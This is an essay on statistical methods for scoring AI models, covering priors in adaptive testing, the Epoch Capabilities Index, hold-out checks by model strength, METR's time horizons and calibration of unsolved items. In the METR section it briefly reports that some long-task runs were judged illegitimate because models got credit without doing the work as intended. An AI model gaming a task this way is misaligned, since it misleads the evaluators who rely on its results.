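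In the earlier example, the best models of three successive years scored 1, 2 and 3. A tester could centre the prior for the fourth year's model at 4, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Twenty correct answers would then give an estimate of 4.41. A colleague who expects progress to speed up might centre the prior at 5, and the same answers would give 5.20. The two estimates differ by 0.79, about four fifths of the difference between the centres of the two priors.

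Using this prior to measure progress is therefore circular. Models with abilities of 4.5 and 7 could both solve all twenty items and both score 4.41. A line through the four years would then rise by 1.12 a year, close to the rate of 1 that the tester assumed, even if progress had sped up sharply. The prior also inflates the scores of models that are weaker than expected. It contributes four units of information, nearly as much as the twenty items, so it raises the score of a model that solved only half of them from 2.00 to 2.92.

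Choi's simulations of learners over time show that a prior based on past growth can either reduce or increase error. Each learner took six short tests, and a program fitted a growth curve to the earlier results to set the prior for the next test. When growth was steady, a simple two-parameter curve cut the typical error on the last test from 0.144 to 0.068. When learners stayed level for a while and then improved late, the same method had an error of 0.263, twice that of a prior that ignored earlier results, and its reported uncertainty was only 28% of the actual error. A trend prior is therefore likely to perform worst when AI progress accelerates, which is when accurate measurement matters most.

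It may also be unfair that two models with identical answers would get different scores because of their dates. In *Prior Distribution and Entropy in Computer Adaptive Testing Ability Estimation*, Suárez-Cansino, López-Morales and colleagues (2022) report that similar worries about fairness to students have discouraged the use of prior information in education. They also warn that overconfidence in a wrong prior can lengthen a test and severely bias its result.

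A trend prior is still reasonable for choosing the first items, because it avoids asking questions that a strong model would certainly solve. The tester can then drop the prior and rescore the same answers for publication.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, the best-known index of this kind, does not use the trend, and its fit includes no release dates or training compute. It combines scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and treats each benchmark like one large item with a score between 0 and 1. The expected score follows the two-parameter logistic curve, with the model's capability in place of ability and a slope $\alpha_b$ in place of discrimination. Actual scores vary around this curve according to a beta distribution, with less variation near 0 and 1. Capability and difficulty both have flat priors from −50 to 50 on a raw scale where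 the difficulties sum to zero. Epoch AI then converts the results to the published scale and reports each model's posterior mean with a 90% interval.

The earlier version by Ho and colleagues instead fitted the curve by least squares with a penalty on large parameter values, which works much like a normal prior. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, whatever the scores. Epoch AI's current rule is stricter because it requires at least four scores between 0.1 and 0.9, though a model that qualifies keeps all its other scores.

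The eligibility rule makes the flat priors workable. On the twenty-item example, a flat prior from −50 to 50 would give a meaningless posterior mean of 27.8. When a model has the four middling scores the rule requires, the data limit the capability estimate from both sides, so the prior's bounds hardly matter.

However, the rule can leave out the newest models. Suppose a new model has results on ten benchmarks, with scores above 90% on seven and middling scores on three. The index would exclude it but keep a weaker predecessor with five middling scores. A trend line through the listed models would then omit the strongest model until someone tested it on harder benchmarks. The rule can also leave out models with few published results at release.

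The steeper a benchmark's slope, the sooner it stops counting as capability rises above its difficulty. The expected score is between 0.1 and 0.9 when capability is within $2.2/\alpha_b$ of the difficulty. Epoch AI gives the example of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI therefore counts towards the four for models with capabilities between about 135 and 156, and WeirdML for models between about 118 and 173. A model at 160 should score 96% on ARC-AGI and 76% on WeirdML, so only WeirdML would count.

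Perfect scores also need a convention, because a beta distribution can't produce exactly 1. Epoch AI lowers them to 0.999 before fitting. For a benchmark with a typical amount of noise ($\sigma_b$ = 0.1), a perfect score then fits best at a capability 4.4 logits above the difficulty. Lowering it only to 0.9999 would make that 4.9. On ARC-AGI the difference is about two points on the published scale. The effect is probably small for models with at least four middling scores, but the replacement value is an arbitrary choice that a flat prior doesn't remove.

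A new model's score may also change after publication. Epoch AI fits all the data together, so new results can move existing scores, as its *FAQ* explains. Ho and colleagues think they somewhat overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models had done well on them. If so, a strong model tested mainly on those benchmarks would at first get too high a score.

An evaluator could apply the idea behind the rule to an adaptive test by reporting no point estimate until a model has failed, say, four audited items. The threshold of four is only a suggestion.

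### Recalibration moves the scale

A prior also sets the zero and unit of the scale when the items are calibrated. Choi tested how much this matters by placing 200 simulated test-takers with fixed true abilities in populations of increasing mean ability and recalibrating the same items each time. When the population mean rose from 0 to 3, the ability estimates for the 200 test-takers shifted by 71% of their spread under the ordinary item response model and by 69% under a model with a bounded scale.

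Choi then kept the population fixed and replaced a 40-item bank with its easier half or its harder half. The estimates on the bounded scale moved by no more than 1.5% of their spread. This is because calibration fits the ability distribution to the prior, whoever the test-takers are. If they are stronger, they solve more items, and the program estimates that the items are easier.

Recalibrating with a year of stronger AI models therefore lowers older models' scores. It also changes what a prior means, because "mean 0, standard deviation 1" then describes a stronger group. Choi recommends anchoring the item parameters by keeping the existing values and estimating parameters only for the new items. Epoch AI instead fixes the scores of its two anchor models, but the other models' scores can still change relative to those two.

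### A sensitivity check

Rescoring stored answers under another prior takes almost no computing and no new model runs, so testers have little excuse for reporting scores under only one prior. They should choose the priors before seeing the results, particularly if they also developed the model.

1. Hold the item parameters fixed, and calculate the 95% lower limit from the answers alone.
2. Score the answers under the usual prior, a normal prior twice as wide, a heavy-tailed prior and flat priors with two different bounds. Record the mode and the mean for each.
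3. Compare the spread of the estimates with the standard error. If the spread is smaller, publish the usual estimate and name its prior.
4. If the spread is larger, publish the lower limit and the range of estimates, with no single score. Never publish an estimate that is below the lower limit.
5. Score every model in a comparison under the same prior. Bock and Mislevy add that fair comparisons also need equal precision, which a model with a perfect record won't have.
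6. Repeat the check with plausible changes to the item parameters. Priors on these matter as well: a penalty on slopes raised strong models' scores in the time-horizon estimates of METR, an AI evaluation organisation.

For the model that solved ten of the twenty items, the modes under these priors run from 1.66 to 2.00. This spread of 0.34 is less than the standard error of about 0.45, so the choice of prior matters little. For the model that solved all twenty, the modes run from 3.54 to 10, and we can't tell from its answers which is closest to its true ability. Its entry could read "above 3.82 (95% confidence, no prior); estimates from 3.5 to 10 depending on the prior; no point estimate".

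The entry should make clear that the range covers only the priors the tester tried and is not a confidence interval. A flat prior with a higher bound would extend it. If there is room, a small table with one row for each prior is better than the range alone, because readers can then find the assumption they consider most reasonable.

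## Checking the method by holding out the strongest models

Rescoring a model under several priors shows how much its estimate depends on the prior, but not which prior gives the most accurate estimate. Nobody knows that for a new model, but a tester can find out for older ones by calibrating the items without the strongest of them and checking how accurately the test scores those models. Their answers are already on file, so the check takes only computing time.

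### Why a random split hides the problem

Most published checks hold out a random share of the models. If m models remain for calibration, each held-out model has a 1/(m + 1) chance of being stronger than all of them, so a test group of t models contains t/(m + 1) such models on average. The main ATLAS check on ARC calibrated on 3,747 models and tested 417, so the average is 0.11 models. In about nine out of ten random splits of this size, no test model is stronger than every calibration model.

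Even if a random split held out a record-breaking model, a large error on it would barely change the average. An error of 3 units on one model adds only 0.007 to the mean error across 417 models. A random split can therefore give an excellent result for a method that fails on every record-breaking model.

### Splitting by strength

The hold-out has to copy the situation that the tester is worried about:

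1. Rank the models and choose a cut. Models below it calibrate the items, and models above it take the test. Near-copies of a held-out model, or the same model at another reasoning setting, must not stay in the calibration group.
2. Redo the whole calibration on the weaker models, including the item filters. If the filters run on all the models first, hard items survive that the weaker models alone would have caused the program to delete.
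3. Link the new scale to the old one.
4. Run the adaptive test on the held-out models from their stored answers, with the usual prior and stopping rule.
5. Compare the results with a reference that has room at the top. Abilities from a calibration that includes the strong models will do if those models fail some items. A separate set of harder items is better, because the reference then shares no answers with the test.
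6. Repeat with several cuts, and with a random calibration group of the same size as a control, since a smaller group makes any calibration noisier.

The linking step is easy to forget, but without it a correct estimate can look like a large error. If abilities on the full scale follow a standard normal distribution, the weaker half of the models has a mean of −0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.60. A calibration that sets this half to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 moves a model from 2 to 4.6. The weaker models appear in both calibrations, so they can be used to link the two scales.

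By the same arithmetic, that model lies 4.6 standard deviations above the centre of a standard normal prior fitted to the weaker half. The hold-out therefore shows the full extent to which the prior shrinks the model's estimated ability toward the centre, while a random split shows very little of this shrinkage.

### Which errors to plot

The horizontal axis should be the model's reference ability minus the ability of the strongest calibration model. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) includes a similar plot for the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet, with true accuracy on the horizontal axis and the calibration models' range shaded. When that range covers all the models, a regression trained on the calibration models' answers has less than half the error of a plain random sample. When the calibration models all score below 80%, the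 regression still does well on models inside the shaded range but much worse on models above it.

Signed error in ability is the most useful choice for the vertical axis, because shrinkage pushes the estimates for strong models in one direction and absolute error hides the direction. The table uses the earlier example of twenty items with a = 1 and b = 2, a standard normal prior and the posterior mode. It assumes that the strongest calibration model has an ability of 2 and that each tested model gets exactly its expected score.

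| Distance above the strongest calibration model | True ability | Estimate | Error | Error in standard errors | Error in predicted success on an item with b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.66 | −0.34 | −0.7 | −4.0 points |
| 1 | 3 | 2.44 | −0.56 | −1.2 | −3.3 points |
| 2 | 4 | 3.00 | −1.00 | −2.0 | −2.9 points |
| 3 | 5 | 3.31 | −1.69 | −3.1 | −2.9 points |
| 4 | 6 | 3.45 | −2.55 | −4.5 | −2.8 points |

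The error in ability grows more than sevenfold while the error in predicted success on an easy item shrinks. A tester who plots only errors in predicted accuracy, on a bank made up mostly of easy items, would conclude that the method gets better above the calibrated range. The column in standard errors shows whether the reported uncertainty can be trusted, and here it can't be from a distance of about 2. (All this assumes that the item difficulties are right. In a real hold-out, errors in the difficulties come on top.)

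The accuracy of strong models is also easier to estimate in percentage terms. With a random sample of 50 items, the standard error is 7.1 percentage points for a model with a true accuracy of 50%, but 3.1 points for a model with a true accuracy of 95%. Zhang and colleagues correct for this in part of their analysis by dividing each error by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where p is the model's true accuracy.

### ATLAS's splits by date and by family

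Besides their random split, Li and colleagues ran two other checks on ARC. In the first, they calibrated on 2,998 models released before May 2024 and tested 322 later ones, leaving out 844 models with no known release date. In the second, they held out all 321 models of the Mixtral family and calibrated on 3,296 others. The table gives the mean absolute error in ability.

| Target standard error | Random split | Mixtral family held out | Later models held out |
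|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.084 | 0.091 | 0.126 |
| 0.2 | 0.120 | 0.107 | 0.157 |
| 0.3 | 0.117 | 0.109 | 0.162 |

Testing models from a family not used in calibration made little difference to the error in the ability estimates, but testing models released after the calibration models raised it by 31% to 50%. The error in reconstructed accuracy rose from 0.032–0.034 to about 0.044 in both checks, so it didn't distinguish a new family from a later release.

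Li and colleagues conclude that the calibration transfers reasonably well to newer models. That seems fair for the models they tested, but it is weak evidence about models stronger than every calibration model, because newer models are not always stronger. Public leaderboards include many small models and fine-tuned versions of old ones, and a modest model from June 2024 counts as "later" even if hundreds of calibration models beat it. The averages cover all 322 models, whatever their strength.

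The reference scores are a bigger problem. Each model's "true" ability was estimated from all the ARC items, using the same item parameters as the adaptive test. If the difficulties of the hard items are wrong, both scores are affected and the error largely cancels when they are compared. If a model solves every item, neither score can measure its ability. The scores also use different estimators, weighted likelihood for the reference and the posterior mean for the adaptive test. For a perfect record on the twenty-item example, these give 5.71 and 3.60, a gap of 2.1 from identical answers. With the same estimator, the gap would have been zero whether the model's true ability was 6 or 60.

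### Training on the bottom, testing on the top

Two studies split models by strength directly. Both concern benchmark prediction, in which a program predicts a model's score on the full benchmark from its answers to a small subset of items. Every model answered every item, so the experimenters know each true score exactly and don't need item parameters to compute it.

Zhang and colleagues compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with results from at least 84 models. In the random split, they calibrated on three quarters of the models. In the split by strength, they calibrated on the weakest 50% and tested on the strongest 30%. They repeated each experiment 100 times. The table gives the mean error in percentage points for five of the methods.

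| Method | Random split, 50 items | Split by strength, 50 items | Split by strength, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Regression on a random sample | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| P-IRT | 3.5 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| GP-IRT | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Augmented inverse propensity weighting | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The regression learns how the calibration models' answers to the chosen items relate to their overall scores. It is one of the best methods when the models are split at random, but one of the worst when they are split by strength. Adding items hardly helps, which suggests that the error comes from bias rather than noise. Going from 50 items to 200 reduces the regression's error by only 2.5 points, while it cuts the random sample's error by more than half.

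P-IRT is the method most similar to an adaptive test. It estimates a model's ability from the chosen items and uses the predicted chance of success for the rest. GP-IRT blends this with a weighted average of the observed answers. Both did far better than regression but worse than the plain random sample, and they fell further behind it as the number of items grew. So the response curve gives some information about stronger models, but not enough to beat a method that ignores the other models.

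The second study, *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026), used seven benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. It drew 30 calibration models from the whole range, from the bottom 70% or from the bottom 50%, and in the last two cases tested on the top 30%. The calibration group always had 30 models, so its size can't explain the differences between the cases. The program used 10% of the items. The errors are root mean square errors.

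| Method | Whole range | Bottom 70% to top 30% | Bottom 50% to top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own regression method | 1.9 | 8.6 | 11.4 |
| GP-IRT | 2.4 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Mean of a random sample | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Augmented inverse propensity weighting | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.6 |

The middle column is the most worrying, because the error of the best ordinary method more than quadrupled even though there is no gap between the bottom 70% and the top 30%. Rankings also got worse. With calibration on the bottom 50%, that method put about 24% of pairs of strong models in the wrong order, compared with 8% in the ordinary setting and 12% for a random sample in the same split.

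As in ATLAS, testing models from an unfamiliar family reduced accuracy little. When Bowyer and colleagues held out whole families such as Qwen and Meta's Llama, the error of their regression method stayed at 1.9. They advise against using their chosen subsets on models much stronger than the calibration models, because such models may pass every item in them.

None of the methods in these experiments chooses items adaptively, so the results apply to prediction from weaker models, not to adaptive selection. An adaptive test could do better, because it moves to harder items, or worse, because it relies most on the item difficulties that are estimated least well from the weaker models' responses. A tester can find out only by running the hold-out with the adaptive test.

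### How augmented inverse propensity weighting works

This estimator ranked first in both studies when they split the models by strength. It starts from a random sample of items and uses the calibration models only to correct for chance differences between the sample and the full benchmark. Suppose the benchmark has N items and the new model answers n of them.

The first step is to take the new model's mean score on the sample, $\bar s$. Next, the program fits a ridge regression (a linear regression that penalises large weights) for this one model. Each sampled item is a data point, the calibration models' scores on the item are the inputs, and the new model's score on it is the output. The regression then predicts the new model's score on every item, sampled or not. Finally, the program compares the average prediction on the unsampled items, $\bar g_{\text{rest}}$, with the average prediction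 on the sampled ones, $\bar g_{\text{sample}}$, and shifts the mean score by the difference:

$$\hat s=\bar s+\frac{N-n}{N}\left(\bar g_{\text{rest}}-\bar g_{\text{sample}}\right).$$

For example, a model answers 50 items out of 1,000 and gets 90% right. The predictions average 90% on those 50 items and 86% on the other 950, so the sample was probably easier than the rest of the benchmark. The correction is 0.95 × (−4) = −3.8 points, and the estimate is 86.2%.

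The method is safe above the calibration models because only the difference between the two averages counts. If the regression underrates a strong model by the same amount on all items, the error cancels. If the regression learns nothing and predicts the same score everywhere, the correction is zero and the estimate is the plain sample mean. (The "propensity" in the name is the chance that an item enters the sample. In a simple random sample it is the same for all items, so the weights drop out.)

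The gain depends on how well the predictions match the model's actual answers. In a large benchmark, a correlation of ρ cuts the variance by at most a fraction ρ², so a correlation of 0.7 reduces the typical error by up to about 29% and one of 0.5 by up to about 13%. Zhang and colleagues measured reductions of 30.4% in the random split and 12.6% in the split by strength, as one would expect if strong models' answers are harder to predict from those of weak ones. With 200 items, the reduction in the split by strength fell to 2.3%. In Bowyer and colleagues' splits by strength, the confidence intervals of this estimator and the random sample overlapped. Doubling the sample is the simpler remedy. In the split by strength, 100 random items gave an error of 3.1 points, compared with 4.0 for the weighted estimator with 50.

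The estimator can't correct the results of an adaptive test, because the adaptive program picks items based on earlier answers and gives many items no chance of selection. It also can't measure ability beyond the hardest items in the bank. If the model solves all 50 sampled items, the regression predicts success on every item in the bank and the estimate is 100%.

A tester can check the calibration with little extra work by giving each new model perhaps 100 random items alongside the adaptive test, then comparing the accuracy on those items with the accuracy that the ability estimate implies for the whole bank. At a true accuracy of 95%, the random sample has a standard error of 2.2 points, so a difference of five points or more would be a reason to distrust the calibration.

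### What leave-one-out refits test

Results from *GIM* (2026) look much more reassuring. Patel, Rezende and McClain calibrated 820 reasoning problems on AI models at various thinking levels, counting each combination of model and level as a separate test-taker. They removed each of the 47 test-takers in turn, recalibrated the problems on the other 46 and scored the missing one with the new parameters. Scores moved by a median of 0.024 logits and at most 0.063, on a leaderboard that spans about three logits.

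For most of the 47 configurations, this is interpolation, because stronger and weaker ones remain in the data. The refit shows that no single test-taker determines the item parameters, but these cases don't test whether the scale holds above its top end.

One of the refits removed the strongest configuration, so the maximum of 0.063 covers that case too. That configuration was probably only slightly stronger than the best one remaining, though, because the 47 configurations come from only 22 models, and removing one often leaves similar configurations of the same model. GPT-5.4 Pro's two highest thinking levels, for instance, differ by 0.012 logits. The bank also includes problems far too hard for the strongest configuration, which has an ability of about 1.63, while problem difficulties run up to 14.9. No configuration gets full marks on more than about 39% of the problems, so the refit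 never had to score a nearly all-correct record. The test-takers also answered the full bank rather than an adaptive selection.

In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) checked item difficulties with leave-one-out refits. They calibrated their non-agentic benchmarks on 12 models with 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters, taking one from each of ten tiers of a public leaderboard and one more from each end. They conclude that 12 models are enough for stable difficulties.

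With so few models, the choice of which one to hold out matters a great deal. Removing a middling model leaves roughly the same difficulty estimate for an item that the stronger models solve and the weaker ones fail. But if the strongest model is removed, an item that only it could solve has no solver left, and its estimated difficulty then depends on the prior. A summary over the whole benchmark can easily miss this. If 10 items out of 500 move by 3 units each and the others by 0.05, the average shift is only 0.11. A tester should therefore report the shifts for the hardest items separately.

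To test extrapolation with such a refit, the tester can remove the strongest model with all its settings, then the two strongest, and so on. The tester should continue until the best removed model is as far above the best remaining one as the next release is likely to be above the strongest model used to calibrate the current bank. If the bank gets new calibration data once a year, this gap is about a year's progress. If the stored results contain no gap that wide, the error at that distance is unknown, and extending the plotted curve to reach it would itself be extrapolation.

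## Extrapolating difficulty: the case of METR's time horizons

A hold-out can reach only as far as the stored results do, because every difficulty on the scale comes from some model's answers. Testers can avoid this limit by basing difficulty on something else, for example how long skilled people need for each task. A task that no AI model has solved then has a known difficulty before a stronger model arrives. METR's time horizons are the best-known use of this idea. In 2026, when the strongest models came close to the end of the scale, they had the same problem as an ordinary item bank.

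### Difficulty measured in hours

In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the time that human experts took for a task strongly predicted whether an AI model would succeed at it. METR therefore uses human time as the difficulty. For an AI model with time horizon h and a task that takes people a time t, the formula is

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}.$$

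This is the two-parameter logistic curve with ln h in place of ability, ln t in place of difficulty and β in place of discrimination. When t equals h the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The horizon for any other success rate p follows from the same curve:

$$h_p=h\left(\frac1p-1\right)^{1/\beta},\qquad\text{so}\qquad h_{0.8}=h\left(\tfrac14\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

METR's method differs from ordinary item response theory in two ways. The slope belongs to the AI model instead of the task, so the method can represent a model as steady or erratic but treats all tasks as equally discriminating. The task difficulties are also fixed in advance, so METR fits each AI model separately. Adding a stronger model therefore doesn't change the older models' scores, whereas recalibrating an ordinary item bank changes them all.

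According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its estimates, METR measures how long a task takes humans by timing paid professionals as they attempt it and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. The professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average. When METR has no reliable times for a task, it uses an expert's estimate or a time from its own quality checks.

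The formula treats all tasks with the same human time as equally hard, but they aren't. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on each of those tasks, six runs would have given the same result every time on only 3% of them.

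### How the suite ran out

The 2026 estimates use a suite of 228 tasks: 66 short software tasks, 157 longer ones from HCAST and five machine-learning optimisation tasks from RE-Bench. Only 31 take people eight hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours.

That was enough for early models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and 3 hours for GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for that estimate. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and their human completion times are guessed more often than those of shorter tasks.

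The upper end of the interval is so far above the estimate because the suite has no tasks long enough for the fitted curve to predict near-certain failure for Opus 4.6. Its 80% horizon was about 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a slope β of about 0.6. On that curve, the model still has a 37% chance of success on a 30-hour task, the longest in the suite. METR would need tasks that take people around 480 hours, or twelve working weeks, for the curve to predict a 90% chance of failure. METR calculates the interval by repeatedly resampling the task families, tasks and attempts at random and refitting the curve. When a sample happens to contain few of the long tasks that the model failed, it has almost no data to keep the estimate from rising very high.

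A single task can change the estimate a lot in this situation. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the Opus 4.6 estimate, then about 14.5 hours, to roughly 8 or 20 hours.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations, scored higher still. METR estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. When METR added the model to its page on 8 May 2026, it included a notice: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." Reporting the horizon as "16 hours or more" is much the same remedy as reporting a lower limit for an all-correct record. External difficulties place unsolved tasks on the scale, but they can't set an upper limit on a model's ability unless the model fails some of those tasks.

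Some of the successes on long tasks may not be genuine either. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks over eight hours to be illegitimate, meaning the model got credit without doing the work as intended. METR checks for such runs and rescores them, but with only 31 tasks in this range, a few missed cases could noticeably change the estimate.

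### One set of answers, many horizons

In March 2026, METR published an analysis of how much its estimates depend on modelling choices, using Opus 4.6 as the main example because it was closest to the end of the suite. The table shows the results for that model. METR originally reported the first figure, and the shared-slope figure is worked back from METR's noise-corrected one.

| Analysis | 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 |
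|---|---|
| Original, with a penalty on slopes | about 14 h 30 min |
| Penalty removed | 11 h 59 min |
| Penalty removed, all failures on tasks under 15 minutes changed to successes | about 9 h |
| One slope shared by all AI models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Correction for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only, with the noise correction | 5 h 20 min |

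Every row uses the same runs of the same AI model, apart from the altered failures and the omitted public tasks. The highest figure is 2.7 times the lowest. METR correctly says that reasonable choices generally give figures inside the published confidence intervals, though the last row's figure is barely inside.

Until 3 March 2026, the fitting program mistakenly maximised the log-likelihood minus a penalty proportional to β², which pulled every slope towards zero. A flatter curve raises the 50% horizons of strong models and lowers those of weak ones. Suppose a strong model succeeds on 75% of two-hour tasks and the fitted curve passes through that point. With β = 1, the curve reaches 50% at 6 hours, but with β = 0.6 it reaches 50% at 12.5 hours. The strong model's 80% horizon falls from 90 minutes to 74. If a weak model succeeds on 25% of the same tasks, the same flattening lowers its 50%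 horizon from 40 minutes to 19. METR found that the penalty had affected 50% horizons in this way and had lowered 80% horizons for all models. Removing it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

Failures on easy tasks affect the estimate through the same mechanism. AI models occasionally fail tasks that take people less than a minute. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on these tasks, so each failure greatly lowers the likelihood of the fit. A failure lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9 when the predicted success rate is 99.9%, compared with 3.9 when it is 98%. The fitting program reduces this penalty by flattening the whole curve, including the part beyond the longest tasks, where there are no data to constrain it. When METR changed all the failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the curve became steeper and the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while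 the 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. The 50% horizon, which is the headline score, fell even though the results had strictly improved, and this is a good reason to be suspicious of any estimate near the end of a suite.

METR tried several ways of fitting the curve that are less sensitive to these failures. One multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995, which plays the same role as the ceiling parameter in the four-parameter model. Another replaces the logistic curve with one that approaches 0 and 1 much more slowly. A third keeps the logistic curve but minimises squared error, so that no single failure can add more than 1 to the total error. Others smooth the observed success rates without assuming a formula for the curve. For Opus 4.6, estimates from reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon.

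To choose between the curves, METR removed one task family at a time, refitted each curve and predicted the missing results. The logistic curve with one slope for all AI models did best, which suggests that estimating a separate slope for each model adds more error through noise than it removes. The test is sound for tasks in the suite, but it can't show which curve is right for tasks longer than 30 hours.

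*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) made a similar comparison for mathematics, applying both METR's method and a formula in which success decays exponentially with human time to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. The two agreed closely on rankings and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude, but their predictions would diverge beyond the data. If both curves cross 50% at the same point and the logistic slope is 1, the logistic and exponential curves predict success rates of 80% and 84% respectively at a quarter of the horizon, but 20% and 6% at four times it.

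### Why five tasks could matter so much

Of the 228 tasks, 34 are public, including all five from RE-Bench. Leaving out the public tasks changed most models' 50% horizons by no more than 5–10%, but cut Opus 4.6's by 40%. Contamination is an obvious possible cause, though Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench tasks.

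METR attributes this to Opus 4.6 being especially good at optimisation, which the RE-Bench tasks involve. On one of these tasks, the success rate rose from 0% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5, to 100% for Opus 4.6. On three others, success rates rose from 25–50% to 86–100%.

These results give no reason to prefer the private figure to the full one as a general measure of ability.

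## Calibrating new items that no available model can solve

METR can estimate the difficulty of a task that no AI model has solved because people have done it and timed themselves. Most new items have no human times, so testers have to estimate their difficulty from AI models' answers. They usually do this with online calibration, which only works if some test-takers solve the new item.

### Online calibration

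*Optimizing calibration designs with uncertainty in abilities* explains that item banks need a steady supply of new items because old ones become overexposed or obsolete. Online calibration mixes a few new items into an adaptive test made of calibrated ones. Only the calibrated items count toward the test-taker's score, but the answers to the new items show how hard they are for people of known ability. According to *Bayes Nets in Educational Assessment* (2013), testers normally treat the parameters of the calibrated items as known, which puts the new items on the existing scale.

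When testing people, testers hide new items among scored ones because people try less hard when they know an answer doesn't count. With AI models, a tester can usually run the stored models on the new items instead, and the statistics are the same.

Stocking (1988), in *Scale Drift In On-Line Calibration*, developed two methods for this, now called A and B. Ban, Hanson and colleagues (2000), in *A Comparative Study of Online Pretest Item Calibration/Scaling Methods in CAT*, compared them with two methods based on expectation-maximisation (EM), a procedure that alternates between estimating abilities and estimating item parameters:

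- Method A estimates each test-taker's ability from the calibrated items, treats that estimate as exact, and fits the new item's curve to the answers.
- Method B also gives everyone some calibrated "anchor" items and re-estimates their parameters in the same way. The differences between the old and new values show how far the scale has drifted, and the program shifts the new items to correct for it.
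- One-cycle EM uses the whole posterior distribution of each test-taker's ability instead of a single estimate.
- Multiple-cycle EM starts the same way, then adds the answers on the new items to the ability estimates, refits the new items and repeats until the values settle.

In symbols, one-cycle EM chooses the item parameters that maximise

$$\prod_i \int P(u_i\mid\theta,a,b,c)\;g_i(\theta)\,d\theta,$$

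where $u_i$ is test-taker i's answer to the new item and $g_i$ is the posterior distribution of that person's ability, based only on the calibrated items.

Ban and colleagues simulated 30-item adaptive tests from a bank of 520 mathematics items, with ten new items to calibrate. The table shows the typical gap (the square root of their mean squared error) between the true and estimated response curves, in percentage points of success probability.

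| Method | 300 test-takers | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 3.9 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Method B | 3.6 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| One-cycle EM | 3.7 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Multiple-cycle EM | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.3 |

Multiple-cycle EM did best at every sample size, and Ban and colleagues saw little reason to use Method A. But their new items were sound items from real tests. They warn that one-cycle EM may do better when some new items are bad, because multiple-cycle EM lets a bad item distort the ability estimates. The error measure also weights abilities by a standard normal distribution, so only about 0.1% of the weight is on abilities above 3. A method could estimate an item's response curve badly in that range and still have a low measured error.

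Method A remains in use where testers deliberately choose who takes each new item. *Optimal item calibration in the context of the Swedish Scholastic Aptitude Test* (2024) uses it because EM methods would assume that the chosen test-takers' abilities follow a standard normal distribution, which would bias the results. EM methods could cause the same problem when a tester gives hard new items only to the strongest AI models.

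In Method A, errors in the ability estimates bias the estimated discrimination towards zero. Jewsbury and Nydick (2026), in *Analytically Corrected Bayesian Modularization for Local Item Calibration*, correct for this with a formula. Their method draws several plausible abilities for each test-taker from the posterior, fits a logistic regression to each set of draws, and rescales the result. In their simulations, the correction removed most of the bias, including when the adaptive program had chosen which items each test-taker saw.

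### What thirty failures show

None of these methods gives a finite difficulty for an item that every model fails, because the likelihood keeps rising as the difficulty increases. The anchor items in Method B only correct the scale.

The failures do set a lower limit on difficulty. For N models of ability θ that all fail an item, the 95% limit is the difficulty at which this would happen exactly 5% of the time:

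$$b_L=\theta+\frac1a\ln\frac{q}{1-q},\qquad q=0.05^{1/N}.$$

With thirty models at θ = 2 and a = 1, each model's chance of failure at the lower limit is q = 0.905, which gives a difficulty of at least 4.25. With 100 models, the lower limit rises to 5.49. There is no upper limit, since all thirty models would fail an item at b = 8 or b = 80 almost every time.

The limit is only as good as its assumptions:

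- The discrimination a is unknown for an item that nobody has solved. If a is 3 instead of 1, the limit drops from 4.25 to 2.75. If Method A has shrunk the typical discrimination in the bank from 1.5 to 1, a tester who borrows that value gets 4.25 instead of 3.50.
- If the thirty models are really ten sets of near-copies, the limit is 3.05.
- Weak models hardly count. With one model at θ = 2 and 29 at θ = 0, the limit is 2.41.
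- If the item is impossible or has a wrong key, the limit means nothing.

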